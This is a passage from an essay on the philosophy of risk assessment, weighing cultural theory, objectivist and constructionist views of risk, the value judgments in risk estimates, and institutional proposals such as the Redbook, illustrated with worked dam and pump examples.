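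Politics also did little to predict which group people belonged to. Republicans had 20% higher odds than Democrats of being in Extreme Alarm rather than the Concerned Pragmatists, but each step from liberal towards conservative lowered those odds by 10%. All the political and demographic variables together barely improved the predictions. Political ideology had correlated strongly with the worldview scales in Fresno, so if worldviews had produced these four groups, one would expect politics to separate them better.

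The Moderate Skeptics rated AI drivers lowest, although two other groups were more worried about AI. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to distrust, which they say was second-highest among the Moderate Skeptics. But in their own figures, the group ranks no higher than third. About 46% of the Moderate Skeptics distrusted AI with important decisions, compared with 68% of the Concerned Pragmatists and 79% of those in Extreme Alarm.

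The study usefully describes which worries about AI tend to occur together, but it mostly invokes cultural theory rather than testing it. A test would first measure people's worldviews and then ask about AI dangers on which the theory predicts they will disagree. Egalitarians might worry most about companies using AI to replace workers, and individualists about governments using it to watch citizens. If the two groups feared each danger equally, that would count against the theory.

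### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even if cultural theory is entirely correct and people notice the dangers that suit their way of life, knowing their motives does not settle which of their beliefs are true. An egalitarian who dislikes industry may be the first to suspect that a factory is poisoning a river. Her dislike explains why she looked, but it has no bearing on whether the river is poisoned. The same kind of motive can lead one person to a true belief about a factory and another to a false belief about divine punishment.

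The origin of a belief can still affect how much weight other people should give it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a plant is leaking, and a campaigner would call it dangerous 95% of the time if it were leaking and 90% of the time if it were not. Her warning should raise the probability only to about 10.5%. A positive result from a groundwater test that detects 95% of leaks and gives a false alarm 5% of the time would raise it to 68%. Discovering that the campaigner is biased is a reason to run the test, but it isn't evidence that the plant is safe. The owner's denial is equally weak evidence if he would deny a leak just as automatically.

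A cultural theorist could probably have guessed which side each author would take in the dispute over Inhaber's report, but anyone could still check how much steel a wind turbine needs.

Worldviews could do more lasting damage by determining which hazards researchers study. If everyone who funds research fears chemicals but not falls, there will be hundreds of sound studies of chemicals and few of falls. Every published figure could be correct and the overall picture still misleading. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of the field, describes debates about risk as inseparable from questions of power, justice and legitimacy, and reports that cultural theorists care more about how a society reaches its decisions than about the numbers. These concerns are a good reason to ask who chooses the hazards to be studied, but they are no reason to think that one estimate of the deaths from a given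 hazard is as good as another.

Someone who holds that all judgments about risk are equally good cannot consistently criticise anyone else's. If cultural theorists held this view, they could not say that an egalitarian exaggerates the danger of a pesticide, because "exaggerates" implies that there is a better estimate. Shrader-Frechette thinks that values enter every risk estimate, but she denies that all estimates are equally good.

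### Whether experts have worldviews

Kahan says that scientific experts also tend to disagree along cultural lines, though he cites no study of experts when he says so. University scientists in the survey considered nuclear power riskier than business consultants did, which is consistent with his claim but has other possible explanations. People who distrust industry may prefer to work at universities, and consultants may know different facts or want to keep their clients.

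Some cultural theorists, including the anthropologist Steve Rayner, have held that worldviews belong to institutions, and that people take on the outlook of whichever one they are in. On this view, an engineer might judge the same hazard differently at a power station and at a parents' meeting. Kahan proposed testing the idea by moving people at random between places such as nuclear plants, universities and trading floors to see whether their fears changed. He doubted that they would, and knew of nobody who had tried the experiment.

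If experts do have worldviews, Sunstein's plan to protect them from political pressure would not protect their estimates from their own politics. Given Kahan's findings about careful reasoners, we can't assume that intelligence or training would correct for this. However, his surveys covered the general public, and an engineer who has spent years recording pump failures has more evidence to draw on than a layperson who is good with numbers. Engineers also have colleagues who may be eager to find their mistakes, which helps most when those colleagues have differing outlooks.

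An agency could find out how much worldviews affect experts' judgments by giving the same data to experts with different worldviews and asking them separate questions. They might agree on how often a pump fails, differ somewhat on the chance of a meltdown, and differ widely on whether to build the reactor. If the egalitarians consistently gave higher failure rates than the individualists, the agency would have grounds to recheck the failure records before relying on either group's figures.

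## Whether risk is a fact, a construction or both

Two engineers with opposite politics may agree on how often a pump fails. An objectivist about risk would say they agree because the danger is there to be measured, like the height of a dam. A constructionist would say they agree because they learned the same conventions for turning danger into numbers, and that people with other conventions are not necessarily mistaken. Several philosophers and risk scientists have tried to combine the two views.

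### Dangers that nobody has noticed

In the 1950s, American shoe shops checked the fit of new shoes by X-raying customers' feet. Most people did not know that the radiation could harm them, and the practice ended after epidemiologists showed that it could. Shrader-Frechette uses the case to show that knowledge improves people's judgments about risk. The case also supports objectivism, because the customers were in danger when hardly anybody thought so. *Hard facts and erratic people*, in Times Higher Education, gives a similar example of people who drink from a well without knowing that it gives them cholera.

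Starr and Whipple, the best-known objectivists, distinguished between what has happened or will happen, the analysis used to predict it, and the public's perception. They accepted that analysts could be wrong, and described analysis as a process of building simplified models from data, anecdotes and statistics, "any of which may or may not be correct" (quoted in Thompson and Dean, *Competing Conceptions of Risk*, 1996). But they recognised only two reasons for disagreeing about a risk: different beliefs about the probabilities and different views of how bad the outcomes are. They thought the public feared nuclear power because it overestimated the chance of an accident, and they hoped to correct this through education.

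Shrader-Frechette (1990), in *Perceived Risks Versus Actual Risks*, lists Whipple and Cohen among the assessors who contrast the "actual risk" that experts calculate with the "perceived risk" that laypeople imagine. She gives eight reasons for thinking that nobody can sharply distinguish the two, and some of these reasons are much better than others.

One of her weaker reasons is that all risks are perceived risks, since we would not know about a hazard that nobody perceived. This shows only that we cannot name today's unnoticed hazards, just as the people in the shoe shops could not have named theirs. She also argues that perceptions can change a risk, because someone who expects to get cancer may suffer stress that makes it more likely. Safety measures can have similar side effects. The Davy lamp made mines safer, but it also let miners work in methane-rich air. An objectivist can accept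 both examples and include people's reactions in the estimate.

A better reason is that "perceived risk" is often an accurate belief about something else. Shrader-Frechette imagines a man who campaigns against nuclear power because American law limited the industry's liability to about 1% of the possible losses from a catastrophic accident. He may know exactly how likely a reactor is to kill him and be worried about who would compensate him for the loss of his house, but an assessor who counts only deaths might say that he misperceives the risk.

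In practice, "actual risk" means an expert's estimate, and experts disagree. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that people exposed to pressed wood treated with formaldehyde could have a 2 in 10,000 risk of cancer over ten years. Experts at the Harvard School of Public Health called the assessment premature, while scientists at the American Cancer Society and the Consumer Product Safety Commission thought the estimate was too low.

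Shrader-Frechette thinks some perceptions of risk are better than others, since accident records can show that some are wrong. She holds that a risk can be both perceived and real, but that nobody can confirm its exact size until the event occurs. Even then the confirmation is weak. A plant could explode in its first year whether the yearly probability was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, although the explosion would be a hundred times more likely in the first case.

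An objectivist can accept most of this if they stop calling the experts' figures "actual risk". Experts and laypeople then both have estimates of the same danger, and the experts' estimates are better only where the experts have better evidence.

### Separating a danger from its description

The risk scientist Terje Aven takes roughly this approach. In a podcast from the University of Stavanger, he separates the concept of risk from assessors' descriptions of it. He says the American sociologist Eugene Rosa discussed the issue extensively about 25 years earlier. As Aven explains it, Rosa was a realist who thought of a risk as an event, and an event is not a social construction. But an assessor's measurement of the event's size is socially constructed, because social factors influence it. Scientific procedures can reduce that influence but cannot remove it.

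Aven uses this distinction against the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who wrote that risks and perceptions of risks are "one and the same". Aven says this makes no sense, because perceptions include feelings that a scientific judgment should leave out. He still thinks laypeople sometimes describe a risk better than experts. An expert who reports only probabilities and historical averages may leave out how little anyone knows, which may be what worries the public.

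He therefore wants assessors to report how strong their evidence is as well as how likely an event is. Assessors might give two accidents each a probability below 1%, one based on long records and the other on assumptions that could easily be false. Commercial flying has had about 0.1 to 0.5 deaths per million flights in recent years, and the data are extensive. Even so, someone has to judge that past flights are a good guide to future ones. For the long-term effects of a new medical treatment, there may be no data.

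Aven distinguishes a risk from its description, so he can explain how a careful assessment can turn out to be wrong. It is harder to say what the risk itself is. Suppose one in 1,000 pumps of a certain model fails each year. Among those over ten years old, the rate is one in 200, and among those that a certain crew maintains, it is one in 2,000. An old pump that this crew maintains belongs to all three groups. Each frequency is a fact, but none of them is simply "the" probability that this pump will fail. An engineer would like to know how often old pumps maintained by this crew fail, but if there have only ever been four, that is too few for a useful estimate.

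Rosa's realism applies to whether the pump fails, which does not depend on what anyone thinks. It does not establish that the probability of failure is equally independent of what people know and how they group the pumps.

### Whether there is such a thing as "real risk"

Kunreuther and Slovic agree that dangers are real, but they write that "there is no such thing as 'real risk' or 'objective risk.'" In their view, people invented the concept of risk to help them cope with danger and uncertainty. They argue mainly that assessors have to use judgment at every stage, from choosing the harms to choosing a dose-response curve.

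Kunreuther and Slovic add that judgment affects how an analyst presents the results. In one experiment, people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read the odds of surviving, such as a 68% chance of living for at least a year after surgery, and others read the same figures as odds of dying, such as 32%. The share who chose radiation was 44% with one wording and 18% with the other, and the effect was as strong for doctors as for laypeople. Kunreuther and Slovic conclude that there is often no right or wrong way to frame a risk.

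The experiment shows that people's choices depend on how someone describes a danger to them. This is a good reason to give patients both versions, but it is not evidence against the view that risk is objective. If 68 of every 100 patients survive, then 32 die, so the two wordings describe the same fact.

The claim that people invented the concept of risk does not show that risk is unreal either. People also invented height above sea level. They could have measured mountains from the centre of the Earth instead, which would make Chimborazo in Ecuador higher than Everest. The ranking depends on a human choice, but surveyors can be right or wrong about a mountain's height on either measure. Little depends on which mountain is higher, whereas the choice of a risk measure can decide which people a government protects, as a constructionist can point out. That choice therefore needs a public defence,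 but its consequences do not make the measurement less real.

Kunreuther and Slovic's position is easier to defend if "real risk" means a single figure that experts could discover without first choosing what to measure. Nobody has found such a figure for coal mining or wind power. On this reading, their slogan is a much weaker claim than it seems, and an objectivist who openly states the chosen measure need not reject it.

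### Risk as a game

Kunreuther and Slovic borrow their conception of risk from the philosopher Paul Thompson and Wesley Dean. Thompson (1990), in *Risk Objectivism and Risk Subjectivism*, had already questioned the usual picture of risk management, in which someone appraises a risk more or less objectively and people then decide subjectively whether to accept it.

Thompson and Dean start by distinguishing definitions from conceptions. Two social scientists who disagree about whether a revolt has to involve weapons can each state a definition and carry on. But people who argue about justice may share the concept and still understand it in fundamentally different ways, as the philosopher John Rawls observed, and a definition will not end their argument. Thompson and Dean think risk is like justice in this respect.

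They place conceptions of risk on a line between two extremes. A pure probabilist thinks that risk is essentially a matter of probability, and that whether people chose a danger is incidental. A pure contextualist thinks that no single feature is essential to risk, just as no single feature is essential to all games. On this view, probability, consent, control and fairness each matter in some discussions of risk and not in others.

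They illustrate the contextualist view with examples from law. The probability of a danger may hardly matter if it is clear that someone freely accepted it, or if someone else imposed it by force.

These cases show that a numerical probability is not always important, but not that there can be a risk without any possibility of harm. A skier who signs a waiver accepts that she may get hurt, and without that possibility she would have nothing to accept. Thompson and Dean also say that people may call a practice "risky" just because it is unfamiliar, without implying any hazard, but it would be clearer to call such a practice unfamiliar. Thompson and Dean concede that hardly anyone holds either extreme view. The possibility of harm seems to be the part of probabilism worth keeping.

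Slovic describes both defining and assessing risk as a game whose rules people must negotiate for each problem. Negotiation is a sensible way to choose a definition, because people can legitimately want different harms to count. But once they have chosen one, they cannot settle by negotiation how large the risk is, just as football players cannot negotiate whether the ball crossed the line, even though people invented the rules. Thompson and Dean deny that contextualism is the same as social constructionism, and suspect that many constructionists overstate their position to stress the importance of social context.

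Negotiation settled a dispute over the Hudson River without resolving the scientific question behind it. The dispute, which began in 1964 and later set the Environmental Protection Agency against five New York utilities, was about whether a planned power project would harm the river's striped bass by drawing in water. After more than a decade of research that cost tens of millions of dollars, biologists still could not predict the long-term effect on the fish when the two sides settled. Shrader-Frechette infers that people should spend less time arguing about whose risk judgments are correct and more time negotiating consent and compensation.

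But the settlement also depended on estimates. It gave the companies credit for shutting down a generating unit in a given week, and the size of the credit depended on how much that unit contributed to the death rate of the bass. The negotiators had set aside a question that nobody could answer and relied instead on this contribution, which biologists could at least estimate.

### Objectivity without freedom from values

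Hansson rejects both the view that physical facts determine risk and the view that risk is a social construction independent of those facts. He regards each as a failed attempt to simplify a complicated concept. Since risk has factual and evaluative components, and objective and subjective ones, the task is to identify them in a given statement and work out how they relate.

Suppose an engineer says that the risk from a dam is 0.02 deaths a year, because there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a flood that would kill 200 people. Her statement combines several claims.

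| Component | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 200 people live where the water would go | A count that anyone can repeat |
| The dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year | The engineer's degree of belief, based on an inspection and on records of other dams |
| The figure should include only deaths | A judgment that lost homes and farmland can be left out |
| A flood that kills 200 people is 200 times as bad as one that kills one | A moral judgment |

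Saying that risk is "both" a fact and a construction is not very informative, since the same is true of house prices and exam results. Hansson's approach is useful when it lets two people who disagree about the dam find out which row they disagree about. Philosophers who think "risk" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, doubt that the rows can always be separated so neatly.

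Shrader-Frechette is more concerned with how to judge a risk estimate that contains values. She adopts the philosopher Helen Longino's division of values into three kinds. Bias values lead people to misinterpret or omit data on purpose, and assessors can and should avoid them. Contextual values come from an assessor's society or circumstances. For example, Shrader-Frechette says that the wish to slow population growth led evaluators of oral contraceptives to overstate the benefits and understate the risks. Constitutive values guide the choice of scientific methods, and no scientist can do without them. When early experiments on beta decay, a form of radioactivity, seemed to show energy disappearing, for instance, physicists kept the law of conservation of energy and treated the result as a puzzle, and the discovery of the neutrino later proved them right.

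Since some values are unavoidable, Shrader-Frechette proposes a standard of objectivity that allows for them. Under this standard, which she calls scientific proceduralism, a judgment about risk is objective to the extent that it explains and predicts events, changes when new facts about probabilities emerge, and survives criticism from scientists and affected laypeople. A judgment that passes these tests need not be certain, but it is reasonable to accept until someone finds a fault in it, much like a court's conclusion.

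Checking predictions against outcomes is a good way to test risk estimates for car accidents but a poor one for meltdowns, which are rare. Rasmussen estimated that a hundred reactors would have one core melt in 200 years. Such estimates therefore have to be tested mostly by criticism, even though critics have the least evidence to use in these cases. A panel of scientists and residents might all accept a figure that is ten times too low.

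Shrader-Frechette also gives laypeople two roles that are easy to confuse. They can refuse a danger, and they can supply evidence, as farm workers do when they report that nobody wears the protective gear an assessor's model assumes. In a later article, *How Some Risk Frameworks Disenfranchise the Public* (1997), she writes that risk victims "have the right to be wrong". This is reasonable as a claim about consent, since a patient may refuse an operation for a bad reason. But the right to refuse a danger does not make a person's estimate of it more accurate, so only supplying evidence contributes to objectivity.

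Hermansson also wants to keep objectivity as an ideal without requiring freedom from values. She finds a more context-dependent meaning of "objectivity" in feminist epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how gender and social position affect what people know.

A critic might say that this changes the subject, since someone who asks whether a risk figure is objective may want to know whether it contains values, and Hermansson has already agreed it does. But people often use "objective" to mean fair. A judge passing sentence has to decide how serious the crime was, and we still call her objective if she would give a stranger and a friend the same sentence. Shrader-Frechette similarly argues that people blame one another for not being objective in this sense, so it must be possible to be more or less objective.

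### Real disagreements and verbal ones

Much of the argument becomes clearer if we replace the word "objective" with a separate question for each of its three meanings.

| | Do dangers exist whether or not anyone notices them? | Can an estimate of a risk be free of values? | Are some estimates better than others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starr and Whipple | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kunreuther and Slovic | Yes | No | Yes |
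| Shrader-Frechette | Yes | No | Yes |
| Douglas and Wildavsky | Yes | No | Disputed |

Everyone in the table accepts that dangers exist, so people who insist that "risk is real" and people who answer that "there is no real risk" are often arguing about what the word "risk" means. The people in the table do disagree on the second question, though less than it may seem. Thompson and Dean, for example, hardly disagreed with Shrader-Frechette about what Starr believed. They objected to her calling him a positivist, because he gave values a role in explaining why people accept some dangers and not others. She answered that she had never denied this, and that she called him a positivist because he excluded values from identifying and estimating a risk.

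Their dispute about cultural theory matters more. Douglas and Wildavsky wrote that "any form of life can be justified" and that "no one is to say that any one is better or worse". Shrader-Frechette takes the second remark to be about judgments of risk. Grammatically it could be about ways of life, and Thompson and Dean think that Douglas and Wildavsky accepted facts about risk, such as statistical probabilities. On Thompson and Dean's reading, the Hima people of Africa's belief that it is dangerous for women to touch cattle helps to organise their society and does not identify a physical threat. But just before these remarks, Douglas and Wildavsky asked whether anyone could judge between two views of risk, which supports Shrader-Frechette's reading.

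Different standards of evidence can also produce a verbal dispute. Thompson and Dean discuss the philosopher Carl Cranor's comparison of science with the American civil courts. Scientists usually want to be at least 95% sure before they add a claim to scientific knowledge, while a court decides only which side has the better evidence. Even if they agree about every study, a toxicologist may say that nobody has shown that a chemical causes cancer, while a judge may find that it made a worker ill.

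One way to test whether a dispute about risk is verbal is to stop using the word. Suppose a resident says that a waste dump is a high risk because nobody asked the neighbours, and an engineer says that it is a low risk because it will probably never kill anyone. If they drop the word "risk", they may find that they agree on both facts. They can still disagree about whether the dump should open, but that disagreement is moral, not verbal, and a better estimate of deaths will not resolve it.

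With the old pump, by contrast, two engineers who agree about what matters and have seen the same records may still disagree. One may think the pump has a true probability of failure that they are trying to find, and the other that there is only a degree of belief that their evidence supports. This is a real dispute about what a probability is, and it has nothing to do with values.

### From "a value enters" to "anything goes"

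Every risk estimate involves a value judgment, but some estimates are still more accurate than others. Suppose a company insures 10,000 houses for $200,000 each. It has made a value judgment by covering the price of a house and not its owner's memories of it. If one in 200 houses burns down every year, the company will pay out about $10 million a year. If it expects only one in 1,000 to burn down and charges accordingly, it will collect $2 million a year for claims and lose about $8 million because its estimate of the fire rate was wrong.

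Shrader-Frechette calls the faulty reasoning an "all-or-nothing" argument because it treats any imperfect knowledge as worthless. She adds that people can reason about things they have constructed. A contract exists only because people made it, yet a court can decide whether someone broke it.

She also distinguishes general principles from specific procedures. Assessors may disagree about whether five years of accident records are enough but still agree that estimated probabilities should match observed accidents. Their argument about the five years makes sense only because they share that principle.

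Relativism about risk can also protect whoever imposes a danger. In her 1997 article, Shrader-Frechette points out that a chemical company is presumed innocent until someone proves wrongdoing. If no estimate of harm is better than any other, nobody can prove it. She compares this to trying to stop murders when nobody ever finds a body. The company could not prove safety either, but it does not have to, because the burden of proof is on its victims.

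However, even when a value judgment allows several answers, others can still be wrong. If it is reasonable to count a death as either 6,000 or 7,000 lost working days, there may be no single correct ranking of two energy systems. But an analyst who gets the number of deaths wrong has made a mistake whichever weighting they use.

### From a real event to a value-free number

The opposite inference, that the number describing a harm is free of values because the harm is real, does not hold either. Shrader-Frechette is right when she writes that "constructs don't kill people", whereas faulty reactors do, but deaths from a reactor do not determine how an assessor should have counted them, and she does not claim that they do.

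If the dam breaks and exactly 200 people die, the deaths confirm the engineer's count of the people in the flood's path. The break is also some evidence that the dam was weaker than she thought. But neither can show whether she should have included the lost farmland in her figure, or whether 200 deaths at once are worse than 200 separate deaths.

An objectivist can reply that the engineer only needs to choose her words more carefully. If she says the expected number of deaths is 0.02 a year, she has not said that deaths are all that matter, and her statement no longer seems to contain a value judgment. This works as long as her listeners notice what she has left out. If she instead says "the risk" is 0.02, an official may assume the figure covers everything worth worrying about, and a farmer whose land would flood may reasonably object that it does not.

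## Whether the value choices can be separated from the calculation

The dam engineer can answer most of the farmer's objection by stating her choices before she gives the number. Defenders of objective risk can generalize this reply to their critics. They say that once someone has chosen which harms to count, how to weight them, how to measure exposure and how to add up the results, the risk is a matter of fact.

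### A risk statement with its conditions

Written out in full, the engineer's claim might read:

Suppose we measure the risk from a dam by multiplying the number of deaths a flood would cause by the yearly probability of a flood. We count only deaths within a month of the flood, include everyone who lives below the dam, and treat each death as equally bad however many other people die. If we estimate the probability from the failure rate of similar dams, the risk is 0.02 deaths a year.

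The farmer can accept this whole statement. So can someone who thinks deaths are worse when they happen together, and that person can write a second statement with a different condition and a higher figure. The two statements don't contradict each other, but either could be false. For example, if 250 people live below the dam rather than 200, the engineer should have said 0.025.

John Stuart Mill already held that a scientist can show which means lead to an end but has no special authority to decide whether the end is worth pursuing. In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished appraising something, which means endorsing an ideal and judging whether the thing meets it, from estimating how far it has the features the ideal requires. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, turns Nagel's proposal into a formula that scientists could use for any value-laden term,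 "If T is operationalized as O, then C", where T is the term, O is a way of measuring it and C is the finding.

Scientists who follow Jeffrey and report only probabilities still have to make judgments about error. They can also state many of these judgments as conditions in the formula. For example, a toxicologist can report one cancer rate "if every borderline growth is a tumour" and another if none is.

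Alexandrova thinks the formula fails, but she accepts a related rule. Once scientists have made their value decisions about measures, methods and standards of evidence, values should play no further part in whether they accept a result. An assessor who changes the weight given to a death after seeing which power station ranks better breaks this rule, even if the new weight is the right one.

A conditional statement leaves open which conditions an official should choose. Alexandrova, writing about well-being, considers three ways to settle this, and the same difficulties arise with risk. Scientists could adopt their community's definition, but its members disagree. They could use every definition, but there are too many, and picking a few requires a value judgment. Or they could leave the definition to philosophers or elected officials and confine themselves to the facts. This last option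 seems natural for risk, since a legislature can order an agency to count only deaths, but Alexandrova rejects it because some value choices arise after the work has begun.

### Choices that arise during the work

Researchers who see divorce only as a loss, for instance, may study people's shock and loneliness just after it, while those who think it can also be a transformation have reason to follow people for years. Risk assessors face similar choices partway through their work. A legislature that tells an agency to count cancers is unlikely to specify whether a doubtful growth in a rat's liver should be included. Even the engineer's short statement refers to "similar dams", and someone has to decide whether a dam of the same age but a different material is similar.

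An objectivist can add a condition to the risk estimate for each value choice. But ten choices with two options each give 1,024 possible statements, and twenty give more than a million, too many for any official to read. In practice most of the choices will barely affect the result, so an assessor can report the few that affect it substantially, provided someone has noticed them.

Some value choices may escape notice. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that social values unavoidably influence the probabilities scientists derive from climate models. Many people build such a model, and each choice depends on earlier ones, so it is very hard to trace how a past preference for one kind of accuracy affects a forecast today. Parker (2014), in *Values and uncertainties in climate prediction, revisited*, raises two objections which suggest that Winsberg exaggerates this influence, but she concedes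 that neither wholly defeats his conclusion. Betz, by contrast, used the United Nations climate panel to argue that scientists can avoid value judgments by hedging. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to "translate" its claims.

Some choices that are hard to list do not express values. Majszak (2025) argues that climate scientists also resolve uncertainty through tacit knowledge and intuition, which are as subjective as value judgments. An experienced engineer may distrust a maintenance log because it looks too tidy. She might struggle to write that down as a condition, but her suspicion is about whether the log is accurate, not how bad a flood would be.

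Alexandrova's other objection is that a strict division of labour wastes what scientists know about values. Psychologists who have studied orphans in institutions have good grounds for thinking that attachment matters to a child's well-being. Similarly, a doctor who treats radiation injuries knows more than most people about how bad they are. Officials therefore have a good reason to ask the doctor before they set a weight, but a weaker reason to let the doctor set it, because the doctor may know little about the other harms on the list.

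### Risk as a thick concept

The philosopher Niklas Möller makes a deeper objection, which would apply even if assessors could list all their value choices. He argues that "risk" and "safety" are thick concepts, like "cruel" or "courageous", and that nobody can decide which things these concepts describe without also evaluating those things.

Philosophers once thought they could split a concept such as courage into a description and an evaluation. On that view, calling someone courageous means saying that she faced danger for the sake of something valuable, and also expressing approval. The description alone determines whom the word applies to, so a person who saw nothing good in courage could still identify courageous people. Möller compares this with body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A person who weighs 81 kilograms and is 1.8 metres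 tall has an index of 25, whether or not anyone thinks that is unhealthy.

He uses several examples to argue that risk does not work like this, because people have to make value judgments before they can say which of two things is riskier.

- **Uncertainty.** A traveller in the jungle comes to a bridge that looks unsafe, and villagers say that such bridges break less than once in 10,000 crossings. At another bridge, a team of scientists makes a careful inspection and puts the chance at one in 5,000. It is not unreasonable to think the second bridge safer.
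- **Distribution.** A new kind of reactor lowers the expected harm to the population as a whole but puts its maintenance workers in great danger. Roadside cables raise a similar question, since they save people in cars but can kill motorcyclists. Norway has banned them, while Sweden has installed more.
- **Delimitation.** Flying kills fewer people than driving between two cities, but many of the single-car crashes are suicides. Without the suicides, driving has the lower expected harm. It seems wrong to call the road more dangerous because some people use it to kill themselves.

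If Möller is right, no formula based only on probabilities and deaths will rank dangers as a competent speaker would. Most philosophers who write about thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, now doubt that these can be split into a description that alone settles what the word applies to and a separate evaluation. Even Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, who still separate the two, think that both help determine what the word applies to.

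The examples are not equally convincing. The traveller can see that the first bridge looks unsafe and has only the villagers' word for the figure of one in 10,000, so she probably should not use that figure for this bridge. With a better estimate, the expected-value formula might give the answer Möller wants. An objectivist can say that the new reactor design carries a smaller risk, but one that is less acceptable because it is unfair to the workers. The suicide example is harder to dismiss. How likely a person who wants to live is to die on the road is a factual question, but an assessor needs to understand why she is asking it to know that the suicides are irrelevant.

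CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on Möller's research project says that the evaluative aspects of risk "do not threaten the objective dimensions" but do call for more deliberation in risk analysis. Several leading defenders of thick concepts believe that moral claims can be objectively true, so for them a concept can be both evaluative and objective.

### Stipulating a definition

One could reply to Möller that scientists may define their terms as they like. If an agency defines "risk" as expected deaths per year, excluding suicides, anyone can apply the definition without making a value judgment, just as anyone can calculate a body mass index.

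Möller accepts that such a definition can be coherent, but objects that it may not answer the question people asked. When a minister asks which of two reactors is safer, she means "safer" in the ordinary sense and expects the answer to use it the same way. If an assessor answers in terms of expected deaths without telling her, he has answered a different question.

Both sides can be right, because a stipulated definition separates the calculation from the evaluation only until someone calls the result "the risk" without repeating the definition. Alexandrova reports how easily experts forget that they have substituted a stipulated meaning for the ordinary one. For example, a British Treasury economist told a civil servant that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

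### The Redbook and its successor

Governments have tried to make the same separation in how they design their institutions. *Why separate risk assessors and risk managers?* gives two reasons for assigning the work to different people. Citizens want decisions about danger to serve society's goals, which is a reason to elect the risk managers who make them, but they don't want politics to influence the facts, so there is also reason to leave the assessors unelected. Critics answer that assessors make value judgments too, and that the people affected have no access to those judgments.

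The 1983 Redbook, written by a committee of the National Academies, examined whether federal agencies would assess risks better if they moved assessors into separate organisations, and if everyone followed uniform guidelines for drawing conclusions from incomplete data. Its first recommendation, of ten, was to maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and considering how to manage them, which agencies can do without separating the organisations. The committee also wrote that assessments contain "policy judgments", so its distinction between assessment and management was not a distinction between facts and values.

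William Ruckelshaus, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, went further that year and said that risk assessment "must be based on scientific evidence and scientific consensus only", according to Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991). An agency that followed this literally could not have chosen between two dose-response curves that fitted the data equally well.

Shrader-Frechette thinks the Redbook contradicts itself, because it admits that policy affects assessors' choices and yet warns that an assessment loses credibility if management considerations seem to affect it. The two claims are compatible if "policy" means a general rule that an agency adopts in advance, such as extrapolating in a straight line from high doses to low ones for every carcinogen, and "management considerations" means pressure in a specific case, such as an official pressing an assessor to clear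 one pesticide.

She proposes strengthening the general rules. Agencies would list the points at which assessors must make a value judgment, and members of the public would help choose the default for each through negotiation, arbitration or adversarial hearings. Laypeople would not make the scientific judgments. Setting the defaults in advance would put many of the conditions of a risk statement on record before anyone knew which company would benefit. A default might still suit some chemicals badly, so assessors would need a procedure for departing from it.

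*Understanding Risk* (National Academies, 1996) shifted the emphasis from separating the two tasks to combining analysis with deliberation from the start. Officials, experts and the people affected would discuss what the problem is, which options to compare and which harms to study, and their answers would guide the analysis.

One of the book's cases is the Mediterranean fruit fly, which threatened California's $2 billion fruit and vegetable industry. In the early 1990s the state sprayed the insecticide malathion where people had found flies, and assessors argued about its effects at different doses and whether residents would really stay indoors. Some critics believed that the fly was already breeding in California, in which case spraying could not eradicate it and the state should have considered biological control. If they were right, the malathion figures could have been correct and still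 of little use. Whether the fly had settled in the state is a factual question for entomologists, so a wider discussion might have corrected a factual error as well as bringing in other values.

### A central expert group or public consent

US Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer proposed giving experts more authority. As Kunreuther and Slovic describe his argument, the public misjudges risks, Congress overreacts, and agencies then regulate so cautiously that the country spends large sums on negligible dangers. Breyer wanted a small central group of civil servants, with experience in Congress and the health, environmental and budget agencies, to make the rules consistent. He compared it with France's Conseil d'État, a prestigious body of senior officials.

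The case for consistency is strong. If one agency spends $100 million to prevent a single death while another could prevent twenty with the same money, people die because nobody compared the two uses of the money. But Breyer's group would need to weigh cancers against car crashes, and civil servants have no special authority to set those weights. Congress could set them and let the group apply them, which would make the group's rankings conditional statements of the kind objectivists recommend.

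Kunreuther and Slovic agree that technical analysis is vital, but they think more of it cannot resolve conflicts over values or overcome distrust, and will probably make disputes worse. They want the public to help assess risks as well as decide what to do about them. In their main example, companies applied to build 81 hazardous-waste facilities in the United States during the 1980s and built only six. Some states took the decision away from local governments, but this often backfired. Opponents could still go to court, where judges might find flaws in the legislation, and the publicity could hurt politicians' chances of re-election.

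Kunreuther and Slovic favour siting guidelines that combine a community's right to refuse a plant with regular inspections and fines for breaking safety standards. A community that accepts a plant on these terms has both consented to a danger and reduced it, although a town that needs money might accept a plant that a richer town would refuse.

### Sensitivity analysis and several measures

Assessors can do a sensitivity analysis on their own, changing one assumption at a time to see whether the answer changes. Suppose a town can afford either to strengthen its dam, which would remove the danger of a flood entirely, or to fix a level crossing where trains kill an average of 0.03 people a year, always one at a time. If the dam failed, the flood would also destroy 100 homes.

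| Assumption | Yearly harm prevented at the dam | Yearly harm prevented at the crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only deaths count, and all count equally | 0.020 | 0.030 | Crossing |
| A lost home counts as a tenth of a death | 0.021 | 0.030 | Crossing |
| The dam's yearly chance of failing is 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.030 | Dam |
| The severity of N deaths is N to the power 1.2 | 0.058 | 0.030 | Dam |

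The council can stop arguing about what a home is worth, unless someone wants to give it a much higher weight. It should pay for another inspection, because the answer to a factual question about the dam could change the decision. The last row depends on a moral judgment, which no inspection will settle.

The method can miss the combined effect of two changes. If the dam's chance of failing were 1 in 6,800, the crossing would still rank higher when only deaths count, at 0.030 to the dam's 0.029. Counting the homes as well would raise the dam to 0.031 and rank it first, though neither change alone reverses the order. An analyst can test assumptions together, but only those that someone has thought of.

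Assessors can also publish several measures without combining them into a total. A 1987 accident in Brazil shows what a single measure may leave out. Two men looking for scrap metal opened a capsule of radioactive caesium, and according to the National Academies, four people died and 50 needed treatment for contamination. The clean-up cost $20 million, and the wholesale value of the state's farm products then fell by half. An official who saw only the number of deaths would have considered it a small local accident. Separate figures work best when an agency chooses them before it has the results, because otherwise a company can calculate many measures and advertise only the ones that make it look good.

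### Evidence about decisions and trust

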